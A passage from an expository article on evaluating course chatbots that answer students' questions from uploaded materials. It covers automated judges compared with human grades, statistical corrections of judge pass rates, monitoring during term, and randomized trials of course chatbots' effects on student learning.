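| Several documents | 5% | 35% | 40 | 11 | 20 |
| **Standard error of the overall score** | | | **3.3 points** | **2.8 points** | **2.8 points** |

The formula allots only 11 answers to questions that need several documents, too few to say much about the type the chatbot handles worst. Raising that to 20 barely reduces overall precision. Even then, a score of 7 out of 20 gives an interval of 18% to 57%, so an instructor who mainly wants to fix this type should give it a much larger share of the graded answers. She could also grade more answers about exam rules, where a rare error does the most damage.

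A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, and repeating questions averages out some of this variation. Until new questions run out, though, grading them is a better use of an instructor's time. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Grading twice as many different questions halves the variance for the same effort as asking each one twice.

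## Automated judges checked against human grades

Grading 240 answers takes instructors about 20 hours. An automated judge, a language model prompted to score another model's answers by a rubric, can do it in minutes and repeat it whenever the chatbot changes. Its scores are useful only if they match the grades given by people who know the course, so instructors still have to grade a sample for comparison.

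### What the judge sees

The judge's prompt contains the chatbot's reply, a rubric and something to compare the reply with. It may also include the student's question and a few sample grades. The judge returns a label or a score, sometimes with reasons. What it can grade depends mainly on the text it has for comparison:

| Text for comparison | What the judge can grade | Verdict on "The exam is open-book", from the old slides |
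|---|---|---|
| The retrieved passages | Grounding | Pass |
| The cited passage | Citation support | Pass |
| The reference answer | Correctness | Fail |

If an instructor asks for a correctness score but supplies only passages, the judge has to rely on those passages and its own training. It will probably pass the open-book reply, regardless of the rubric's criteria for correctness.

Automated judges can come close to human graders on factual questions when they are given a reference answer. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges in *Judge's Verdict*, using 1,994 replies drawn mostly from question-answering tests and company documents. Each model saw the question, the reply and the reference answer, and scored every reply twice, with these inputs in a different order each time. Three trained annotators scored the same replies. The annotators agreed with one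 another at an average kappa of 0.80, and half of the models agreed with the annotators at a similar level.

Han and colleagues also warn against checking a judge by correlation alone. If a judge scored every reply 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, it would rank the replies almost perfectly, but its average would badly underestimate how often the chatbot is right.

### The MacEwan study

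In the MacEwan University study of JAMN Bot, the automated judge agreed with human raters much less closely. Farinas and colleagues wrote 43 questions: 20 on exam deferrals, privacy and scheduling; 15 that combined policies; and 8 that were hostile or out of scope. GPT-5.4 scored the replies on the same 0–2 scales as the three human raters, using the retrieved passages and three sample grades (one high, one middling and one low).

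| | Grounding | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the three people (alpha) | 0.894 | 0.687 |
| People's average score | 1.632 | 1.240 |
| Judge's average score | 1.667 | 1.442 |
| Judge's agreement with people (weighted kappa) | 0.400 | 0.144 |
| Replies where the scores matched exactly | 28 of 39 | 18 of 43 |

(A filter blocked four of the hostile questions before the search, so they have no grounding score.)

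The automated judge's average grounding score was almost the same as the human graders', but its correctness scores were clearly too high. Part of the reason may be that the judge didn't have the reference answers, since the paper doesn't mention providing them. A judge with only the passages can't detect when a grounded reply leaves out a fact that the reference answer requires.

JAMN Bot ran on a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which is cheaper to host. When the researchers repeated the test with the uncompressed version, the judge's kappa for correctness rose to 0.463, while its kappa for grounding stayed about the same at 0.389. They suggest that agreement on correctness improves with answer quality, although the provider and some of the software also changed between the two tests.

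Human graders gave the uncompressed version 1.434 for correctness, a gain of 0.19. The judge's score rose only from 1.442 to 1.481 (the second figure averages three runs), so it missed most of the improvement. A university that relied on this judge would conclude that compression barely reduces correctness. The human graders' stronger agreement on grounding also largely disappeared in the second test (alpha was 0.661 for grounding and 0.643 for correctness), so grounding may not be easier to grade in general.

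The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to compare seven models, including itself. To check for favouritism, they had two other models judge the same replies. The table shows the average of grounding and correctness:

| Model answering | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Qwen3.5 397B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.83 | 1.97 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.77 | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.82 |
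| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, uncompressed | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Command R7B | 1.58 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

All three judges put GPT-5.4 first and Llama 3.2 1B last. But scores for one model varied by about 0.08 in repeated tests, and only two of the six gaps between adjacent models in the GPT-5.4 column are larger than that. The top three models are effectively tied, and the test is too small to show whether GPT-5.4 favours its own answers. GPT-5.4 also scored the weakest model higher and the strongest model lower than the other judges did, so its scores make good and bad chatbots look more alike.

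JAMN Bot's similarity threshold never took effect, so every model received the same six passages per question. The scores on out-of-scope questions therefore show how the models handled irrelevant passages, and the test can't show whether a working threshold would have helped.

### Tuning a judge on expert scores

Instructors can often improve a judge by rewriting its prompt until its scores resemble their own. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, did this for a Python course. They took 170 questions that students had asked about their code, and an expert wrote a reference answer to each. The models they tested used the student's code, the assignment and the test results rather than searching course documents, but their method of building a judge would also suit a course chatbot.

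Their judge compares the reply with the reference answer but isn't given the student's question. It lists the core points, anything missing and anything extra, then scores the reply from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means the reply is acceptable to show a student.

A judge that sees neither the question nor the assignment can penalize useful advice because it can't check whether the advice is relevant. In the paper's example, a student's program converted angles to radians but never stored the results. The model's reply explained this, then added that the final distance should be rounded, not cut off at the decimal point. The judge and the expert both took off a point for the extra advice, even though the assignment asked for rounding and the student's code cut the decimals off.

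To tune the judge, the researchers collected 100 model-written answers, half from a version that tended to ramble and half from one told to be brief. An expert scored them, and the researchers adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores stopped getting closer to the expert's. The final judge gave the same score as the expert on 55% of the answers and came within one point on 92%, with a weighted kappa of 0.655.

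These figures come from the same 100 answers that the researchers used to tune the prompt, so they probably overstate how well the judge matches human grades. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each of which would match an expert on 50% of new answers. On a set of 100, chance alone moves each result by about 5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would typically score about 59% if their errors were unrelated. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the paper doesn't include enough information to tell how large it was here.

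It would be fairer to tune the prompt on 50 answers and report agreement on the other 50, with no question appearing in both halves. The estimate would be less precise, since a 55% match on 50 answers has an interval of 41% to 68%. It would also help to have a second expert grade the answers, to show how closely two people agree on these scores.

Van Mullem and colleagues then used the judge to score the answers educators gave during the course. The educators' answers averaged 2.925 out of 5, compared with 3.335 for Gemini 3 Flash, and they conclude that current models can give better answers than typical educators.

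A human baseline is useful because a score of 3.3 means little by itself, but this comparison favours the models in several ways. The researchers had refined the models' prompt using the same judge and questions, while the educators were trying to help a student quickly. The educators' average also covers only the 134 questions they answered, while the models' average covers all 170. The judge's tuning set contained no answers by people, so its accuracy on short human replies is unknown. It rated 35% of the educators' answers as unacceptable to show a student, which may be due as much to the judge as to the educators.

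### Faithfulness scores and abstentions

Ragas-style measures also depend on a judge, which decides whether the passages support each claim in a reply. The developers of *ragR*, which calculates these measures in the programming language R, compared its judgments with those of two people. They used 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. For faithfulness, the judge and the people checked the same 383 statements:

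| Document | Judge and people: same verdict | Judge and people: kappa | Two people: same verdict | Two people: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 90.1% | 0.257 | 95.4% | 0.604 |
| Policy brief | 93.1% | −0.010 | 95.4% | 0.615 |
| *Alice* | 90.3% | 0.303 | 96.1% | 0.749 |

Kappa is low partly because nearly all the statements were supported. The paper emphasizes another measure of agreement, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and was 0.89 to 0.93. For an instructor looking for errors, though, the low kappas matter more. On the policy brief, a judge that approved every statement would have agreed with the human graders about as often as the real judge did. The real judge flagged some statements, but seldom the ones the human graders had flagged.

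The average scores were closer. For the policy brief, the judge's average faithfulness score was 0.983 and the human graders' was 0.952. This judge may be adequate for estimating a chatbot's overall faithfulness, but it is poor at finding the individual replies that need correcting. It used GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the answers, so a stronger, separate model might do better.

The test included only answerable questions because faithfulness is undefined for abstentions. The score is a share of the claims in a reply, and "I don't know" makes no claims about the subject, so the calculation is 0/0. Scoring it 0 would treat an honest reply like a fabrication, and scoring it 1 would let a chatbot get perfect faithfulness by refusing every question.

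The best solution is to leave abstentions out of the faithfulness average, report how many there were, and score them on the limits scale. Evaluators should also check how their software handles a reply such as "The course materials do not give the exam room." The software might treat this as a factual claim and look for support in the passages. A few passages can't show that something is missing from the whole collection, so the judge could mark a good abstention as unfaithful.

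### Citation support at TREC

The largest of these comparisons for citations comes from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human graders on 45 systems and 36 topics. For each sentence in an answer, the grader read the first passage cited and judged whether it supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.

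When people graded from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. On other topics, where they saw GPT-4o's label first, they agreed with it 72% of the time. The topics differed, but some of the increase probably came from people deferring to the label, which is a good reason for instructors to finish grading before they see a judge's scores.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the people who graded from scratch:

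| Label | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

The automated judge and the human graders ranked the systems in much the same order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was above 0.79, so they agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs of systems. A judge can therefore be useful for choosing between chatbots even if it overestimates how often their citations hold up.

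The human graders also made mistakes. Another person regraded 537 of the disagreements without relying on the earlier labels. On those that people had first graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original grader 31% of the time. Some graders had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently approved statements from memory. One extra grader can't settle who was right, but the result is a good reason to check a few disagreements before assuming the automated judge is wrong.

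GPT-4o's own mistakes included overlooking the end of a sentence and grading a passage as partial support when it was only on the same theme. Both would matter in the databases course. The error in "You lose 10% per day, for at most five days" is at the end, so GPT-4o could miss it. If a chatbot made up an exam room, GPT-4o could count any passage about the exam as partial support.

Thakur and colleagues also had a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, regrade the cases where GPT-4o and the original graders disagreed. It agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the original graders (kappas of 0.60 and −0.20 for cases graded from scratch). Models may make the same mistakes, so agreement among several automated judges, as in the MacEwan comparison, is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

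### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Instructors can use their own grades to correct a judge's overall score. Suppose they grade a sample of the databases chatbot's replies and find that the judge passes 95% of the right answers and fails 60% of the wrong ones. On a larger set of replies, the judge passes 80%.

Some of those passes are mistakes. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge passes 95% of θ and 40% of the rest:

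0.80 = 0.95 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the general formula:

corrected pass rate = (p + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

Here p is the judge's pass rate, s₁ is the share of right answers it passes and s₀ is the share of wrong answers it fails. In this case,

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

The judge passes 80% of the replies, but only about 73% are right. Out of 100 replies, it passes 69 of the 73 right ones and 11 of the 27 wrong ones. The correction fixes the overall percentage but doesn't identify the 11 wrong replies that passed.

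*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests. It shows that raw scores can be too low as well as too high. This judge overrates a chatbot that is right less than 89% of the time and underrates one that is right more often, and it would give a perfect chatbot only 95%.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Its approximate standard error is

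√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

where n is the number of replies the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the instructors' sample. If the instructors graded 200 replies, of which 145 were right and 55 wrong, and the judge scored another 500, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points either way. The instructors' 200 grades alone would have given a margin of 6 points. With this judge and formula, the extra 500 scores make the estimate worse.

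### How ARES uses human labels

Another method starts from the same two sets of scores but makes better use of the instructors' grades. *AutoEval Done Right* describes its principle, called prediction-powered inference: use a small human-graded set to correct the bias in many machine-made labels. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's score on ungraded replies + (instructors' score − judge's score on graded replies)

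Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 500 ungraded replies. On the 200 graded ones, it passes 79% and the instructors pass 72%. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high, so the corrected pass rate for the ungraded replies is 80 − 7 = 73%.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its scores are a poor guide to the instructors' grades. If the judge is worthless, the result is simply the instructors' own average. The table shows approximate 95% margins for the example above and for a better judge that fails 90% of wrong answers:

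| Method | Judge fails 60% of wrong answers | Judge fails 90% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 instructor grades alone | ±6.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| Correction formula, with 500 more replies judged | ±10.2 points | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++, with 500 more replies judged | ±5.3 points | ±4.3 points |

Even with the better judge, the gain is modest. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* warns that adding an automated judge can be less efficient than using human labels alone. Someone also has to write a reference answer for each of the extra 500 questions so that the judge can grade correctness.

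*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues, 2023) trains small language models on artificial examples to judge RAG systems. The judges score whether the retrieved passages are relevant, whether the answer is faithful to them, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. ARES then corrects these scores with about 300 human labels, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Adding the human labels improved the ranking of RAG systems on every dataset tested. Using GPT-4 labels instead gave worse results. The judges don't compare answers with a reference answer, so ARES doesn't measure correctness.

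Prediction-powered inference requires the graded replies to be a random sample of the kind being scored. If an instructor grades extra wrong answers to learn how many the judge catches, the result will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction formula still works then if the judge's two error rates are the same in the graded replies as in the replies being scored. It would fail if the instructor picked replies by the judge's verdict, because that distorts the error rates.

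### Why the correction has to be redone

A judge's error rates depend on whose answers it grades. Suppose the databases chatbot gets a new language model that makes more convincing mistakes, and the share of its wrong answers that the judge fails drops from 60% to 40%. The share of all answers the judge passes rises from 80% to 85%. With the old error rates, the corrected score is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 82%, an apparent gain of 9 points. With the new rates, it is (0.85 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35 = 71%, slightly worse than before.

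*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 5 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw scores put it 13 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a tie. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, at 15 points.

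This happened because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The denominator of the correction formula, s₁ + s₀ − 1, measures this ability. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. For biology, it was 0.09 with Gemma's answers and 0.38 with Qwen's. For mathematics, with the same judge, it was 0.40 and 0.52 respectively. Dividing by 0.09 turns a 1-point error in the pass rate into an 11-point error in the corrected rate.

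Instructors therefore need to grade a new sample when they change the chatbot's model or use the judge for another course. They also need to recheck the judge if they change it or its prompt, but they can do this with replies they have already graded. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and the denominator, with intervals, for each model. When the denominator is close to zero, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better result.

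## Retesting during the course, and what the scores say about learning

An instructor who tests the databases chatbot in August gets a score for the documents and model in use that month and the questions she chose. By October, all three may be out of date.

The uploaded documents change most often. Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues (2026), in *Alan*, describe a University of Toronto chatbot whose collection of slides, transcripts and lab handouts updates automatically during term. The University of Maryland's *AI Solutions Update* (2025) reminded instructors who had copied last semester's course site to replace outdated syllabuses. The model can change too, even if the instructor does nothing. The same update, from autumn 2025, announced plans to move the university's chatbots from GPT-4o to o4-mini and to add GPT-5 to its study assistant.

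Students also ask questions that the test did not cover. Wang, Harjono and Lawrence (2025), in *Towards Reliable Agents*, first tested a chatbot on textbook questions whose answers were always in the book. They then ran it in a computer science course for two years, and teaching assistants graded its replies. Many of the students' questions needed material that was not in the documents, and the team concluded that the missing material was a bigger problem than search quality.

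| | 2023 (75 questions) | 2024 (451 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers, leaving out invalid questions | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Harmful or wrong answers | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Invalid questions | 21.5% | 13.5% |

The chatbot seems to have improved, but it's hard to say why. Between the two years, the team changed the model, rewrote the prompt and added a store of earlier answers, which handled 21% of the questions in 2024. The students' questions changed as well. The fall in harmful answers could be due to chance, since 10.1% of 75 is only about eight answers and the 95% interval for the change runs from an 11-point fall to a 3-point rise.

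### A routine for the term

An instructor who changes one thing at a time, and reruns a fixed set of questions after each change, can more easily tell which change affected the answers. She should first run the set twice with nothing changed, to see how many answers go from right to wrong on their own. She should also rerun it every few weeks, in case the provider has changed the model without telling her.

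The total score can hide a serious new error. Suppose the databases chatbot gets 66 of 80 questions right before a model upgrade and 67 after it, because the upgrade fixed five answers and broke four. If one of the four broken answers is about the closed-book rule, the upgrade has made the chatbot worse for students, even though the score went up.

When the syllabus changes, she should also update the reference answers, or the chatbot will lose marks for giving the new rule.

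A fixed set can't catch problems with questions that nobody thought to include, so staff should also grade a fresh random sample of real conversations each week. If a fault affects a share r of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With 30 conversations, staff have a 79% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of conversations, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. After ten weeks and 300 conversations, they have a 95% chance of having seen the rarer fault.

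A few heavy users can make up a large share of such a sample. At Toronto, about ten students sent Alan 50 or more questions each, together at least 500 of the 2,217 it recorded. A random sample of 30 questions would include about seven from those students. Taking at most one conversation per student each week prevents this, but the sample then represents the overall traffic less accurately.

Staff should record each error with its cause, its fix and the result of a new test:

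| Wrong reply | Cause | Fix | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The exam is open-book." | Old slides still in the files | Delete the slides | Ask about exam notes and calculators |
| "The materials give no late penalty." | Search missed the rule | Keep the heading "Late work" in the passage | Ask in five students' wordings |
| "The project is due in week 10." | Instructor moved the deadline in class | Upload the announcement | Ask for the date and the weekday |

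After a few weeks, the log also shows which cause is most common. If most errors come from missing announcements, a better model won't help much.

### Putting corrections into the materials

Lian's system, MARK, lets an instructor correct the chatbot's replies. She picks a reply from a list, types a better answer next to it and clicks Save. The software immediately adds her text to the database the chatbot searches, so the next student who asks can get the corrected answer.

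This is a quick way to fix the answer to a common question, but MARK adds the correction to the collection without removing the document that caused the error. In the databases course, a search could return both "The exam is closed-book" and the old slides, and the model could answer from either. Corrections also go out of date. A note that the project is due on 14 November will be wrong next year, and it may be harder to find than a line in the syllabus. The instructor should therefore correct the source document where there is one, and date any separate notes.

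Wang and colleagues added a store of earlier answers, which carries a similar risk. It reuses an old reply when a new question is at least 95% similar to an earlier one. "When is assignment 2 due?" and "When is assignment 3 due?" might well pass that threshold, so the fixed set should include pairs like this.

Once an instructor has corrected a reply, she needs to remove its question from the test set, because the chatbot can now find her answer and copy it. Old forum threads cause the same leakage. Suppose the chatbot gets 60 of 80 test questions right and she corrects its replies to the other 20. On a second run it could score 80 out of 80, while its score on new questions might still be close to 75%. She can keep the 20 questions on a separate list to check that the corrections still work, and replace them in the test set with new questions of the same types.

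Lian doesn't report accuracy before or after corrections, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

### What student ratings measure

Surveys take much less work than grading, and many chatbot studies rely on them. Seshadri and colleagues deployed Alan in a first-year programming course in early 2025. Of 453 students, 251 registered. Conceptual questions made up 63% of the queries, lab questions 17% and administrative ones 7%. After the final exam, 40 students answered a voluntary survey and rated Alan's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5 overall. They gave it 4.2 for conceptual questions, 3.9 for administrative ones and 3.7 for problem-solving.

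The 40 students who replied are 16% of those who registered, and students who stopped using Alan in February were probably less likely to reply. If the other 211 had all given it a 3, the average would be about 3.2.

Seshadri and colleagues don't report scores for correctness or citation support. One student was "sure Alan has the most accurate definitions" of the course's concepts. This comment is good evidence that the student trusted Alan, but not that the definitions were accurate.

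The evaluation of Beacon is clearer about what it measures. Gray and Hobbs used questionnaires and interviews to ask whether students found Beacon useful and trustworthy, and whether it made asking for help easier. Students' opinions are the best evidence for some of this, since only the student knows whether embarrassment kept him from emailing the lecturer. Students trusted Beacon more than general chatbots but were still wary of answers they hadn't verified.

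Whether students act on that caution is another matter. Alan's citations are clickable, but its evaluation doesn't include how often students clicked them. An instructor could log this easily:

source-opening rate = cited replies where the student opened a source / all cited replies

If students rarely open the sources a chatbot cites, good citations give them little protection. A high rate of opening them is harder to interpret, because a student may open a slide to study it rather than to check the reply.

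Learners seldom reported the errors that Li, Song and colleagues planted. A thumbs-down button will therefore probably miss most wrong answers, so staff can't use it in place of a random sample.

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, offer a way to study this with real coursework. They examined 315 conversations between 182 Johns Hopkins students and ChatGPT during short quizzes in late 2023. For each conversation, they recorded whether ChatGPT's reply was correct, whether it was relevant, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. These records distinguish students who copied a wrong answer from those who spotted the mistake and answered correctly. Overall, students relied on ChatGPT rather little, but they were new to it and it had no course documents to cite, so students today may treat a course chatbot quite differently.

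### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested whether access to a course chatbot improved students' results. Its provost asked for the study before offering the chatbot to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*.

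The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors who had volunteered. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 to add the chatbot to their course sites. The chatbot used GPT-4o and searched materials each instructor selected.

| Outcome, sections of the same course | Effect of access, in standard deviations (SD) |
|---|---|
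| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Page views on the course site | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 |

A fall of 0.37 SD would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, including those matched only with similar ones, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. First-generation students' grades fell more than twice as much as other students' grades.

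Liu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot drew students away from existing course activities without improving their results. Some of this shift would be harmless, such as asking the chatbot for a deadline instead of opening the syllabus. But participation here means discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, which a chatbot can't replace.

Few students used the chatbot, which weakens this explanation. The most detailed criticism of the trial, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), quotes figures from the trial paper showing that about 15% of students with access used the chatbot at least once, and about 40% of those had only one session. Bartanen argues that such light use should have had no measurable effect.

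Arithmetic supports him. If only users were affected, and 15% of students in the same-course sections used the chatbot, each user's grade would have had to fall by 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, the figure would be 6 SD, which isn't believable.

So if access did lower grades, most of the effect must have reached students who never opened the chatbot. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* confirms that the findings held for these students. According to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to classroom AI, one possibility in the paper is that an official chatbot made AI use seem expected or allowed. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT or other tools. This could have happened, but it is a large effect to attribute to a link that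 85% of students never used.

Differences between instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. The researchers randomized 30 instructors, not 2,379 students, and a strict grader lowers the marks of a whole class. If instructors' average grades normally vary by 0.4 SD, two random groups of 15 would differ by up to 0.29 SD in 95% of trials, even if the chatbot had no effect. The 0.4 is a made-up figure. Matching instructors by course removes some of the variation, but not differences in how strictly they grade. An instructor who sets fewer online quizzes will also have lower recorded participation, with or without a chatbot.

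In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the study, says, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put the wider launch on hold, which is reasonable given that the result is worrying but hard to explain.

### What the trial implies for accuracy testing

The trial's main results don't include a score for the chatbot's correctness, abstentions or citations. Excellent or poor answers would both be consistent with the fall in grades, since so few students read them. The trial is therefore not evidence that accurate answers harm learning, or that testing accuracy is pointless. To find out how accuracy affects learning, researchers would have to vary it, as Li, Song and colleagues did by planting errors.

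An instructor can't infer better grades from a good accuracy score, because students may not use the chatbot, or may use it without wanting to be taught. Of the requests to Maryland's chatbot, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors were using the setting that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it when the term ended. When Lian's students typed "How to solve Homework 5.6", MARK gave them the complete solution. If that solution was right and cited the lecture notes, it would get full marks on all three scales, although the students might have learned more by struggling with the problem.

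Other trials have had better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors, role-plays and course guides. Exam scores rose by 0.26 SD when averaged by class, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.51. The exams were mostly supervised and on paper, which makes them a better measure of learning than Maryland's final grades. But the trial couldn't separate the effects of the different tools, so it doesn't show that a question-answering chatbot would help.

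Satisfaction ratings in that trial's course evaluations didn't detectably change, so an instructor relying on them would have missed the gain in exam scores. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 students preparing for an exam with an AI tutor. But *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference in performance in a marketing course whose tutor searched documents, as a course chatbot does.

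An instructor who wants to know whether her chatbot helps students learn needs an exam that they take without it, and a comparison group that didn't have access. With only two class sections, she would face a worse version of Maryland's problem, because any difference between the sections could be due to the teacher, the timetable or the students. Several instructors would have to pool their classes, mark the exams to one standard, and record how many students used the chatbot.
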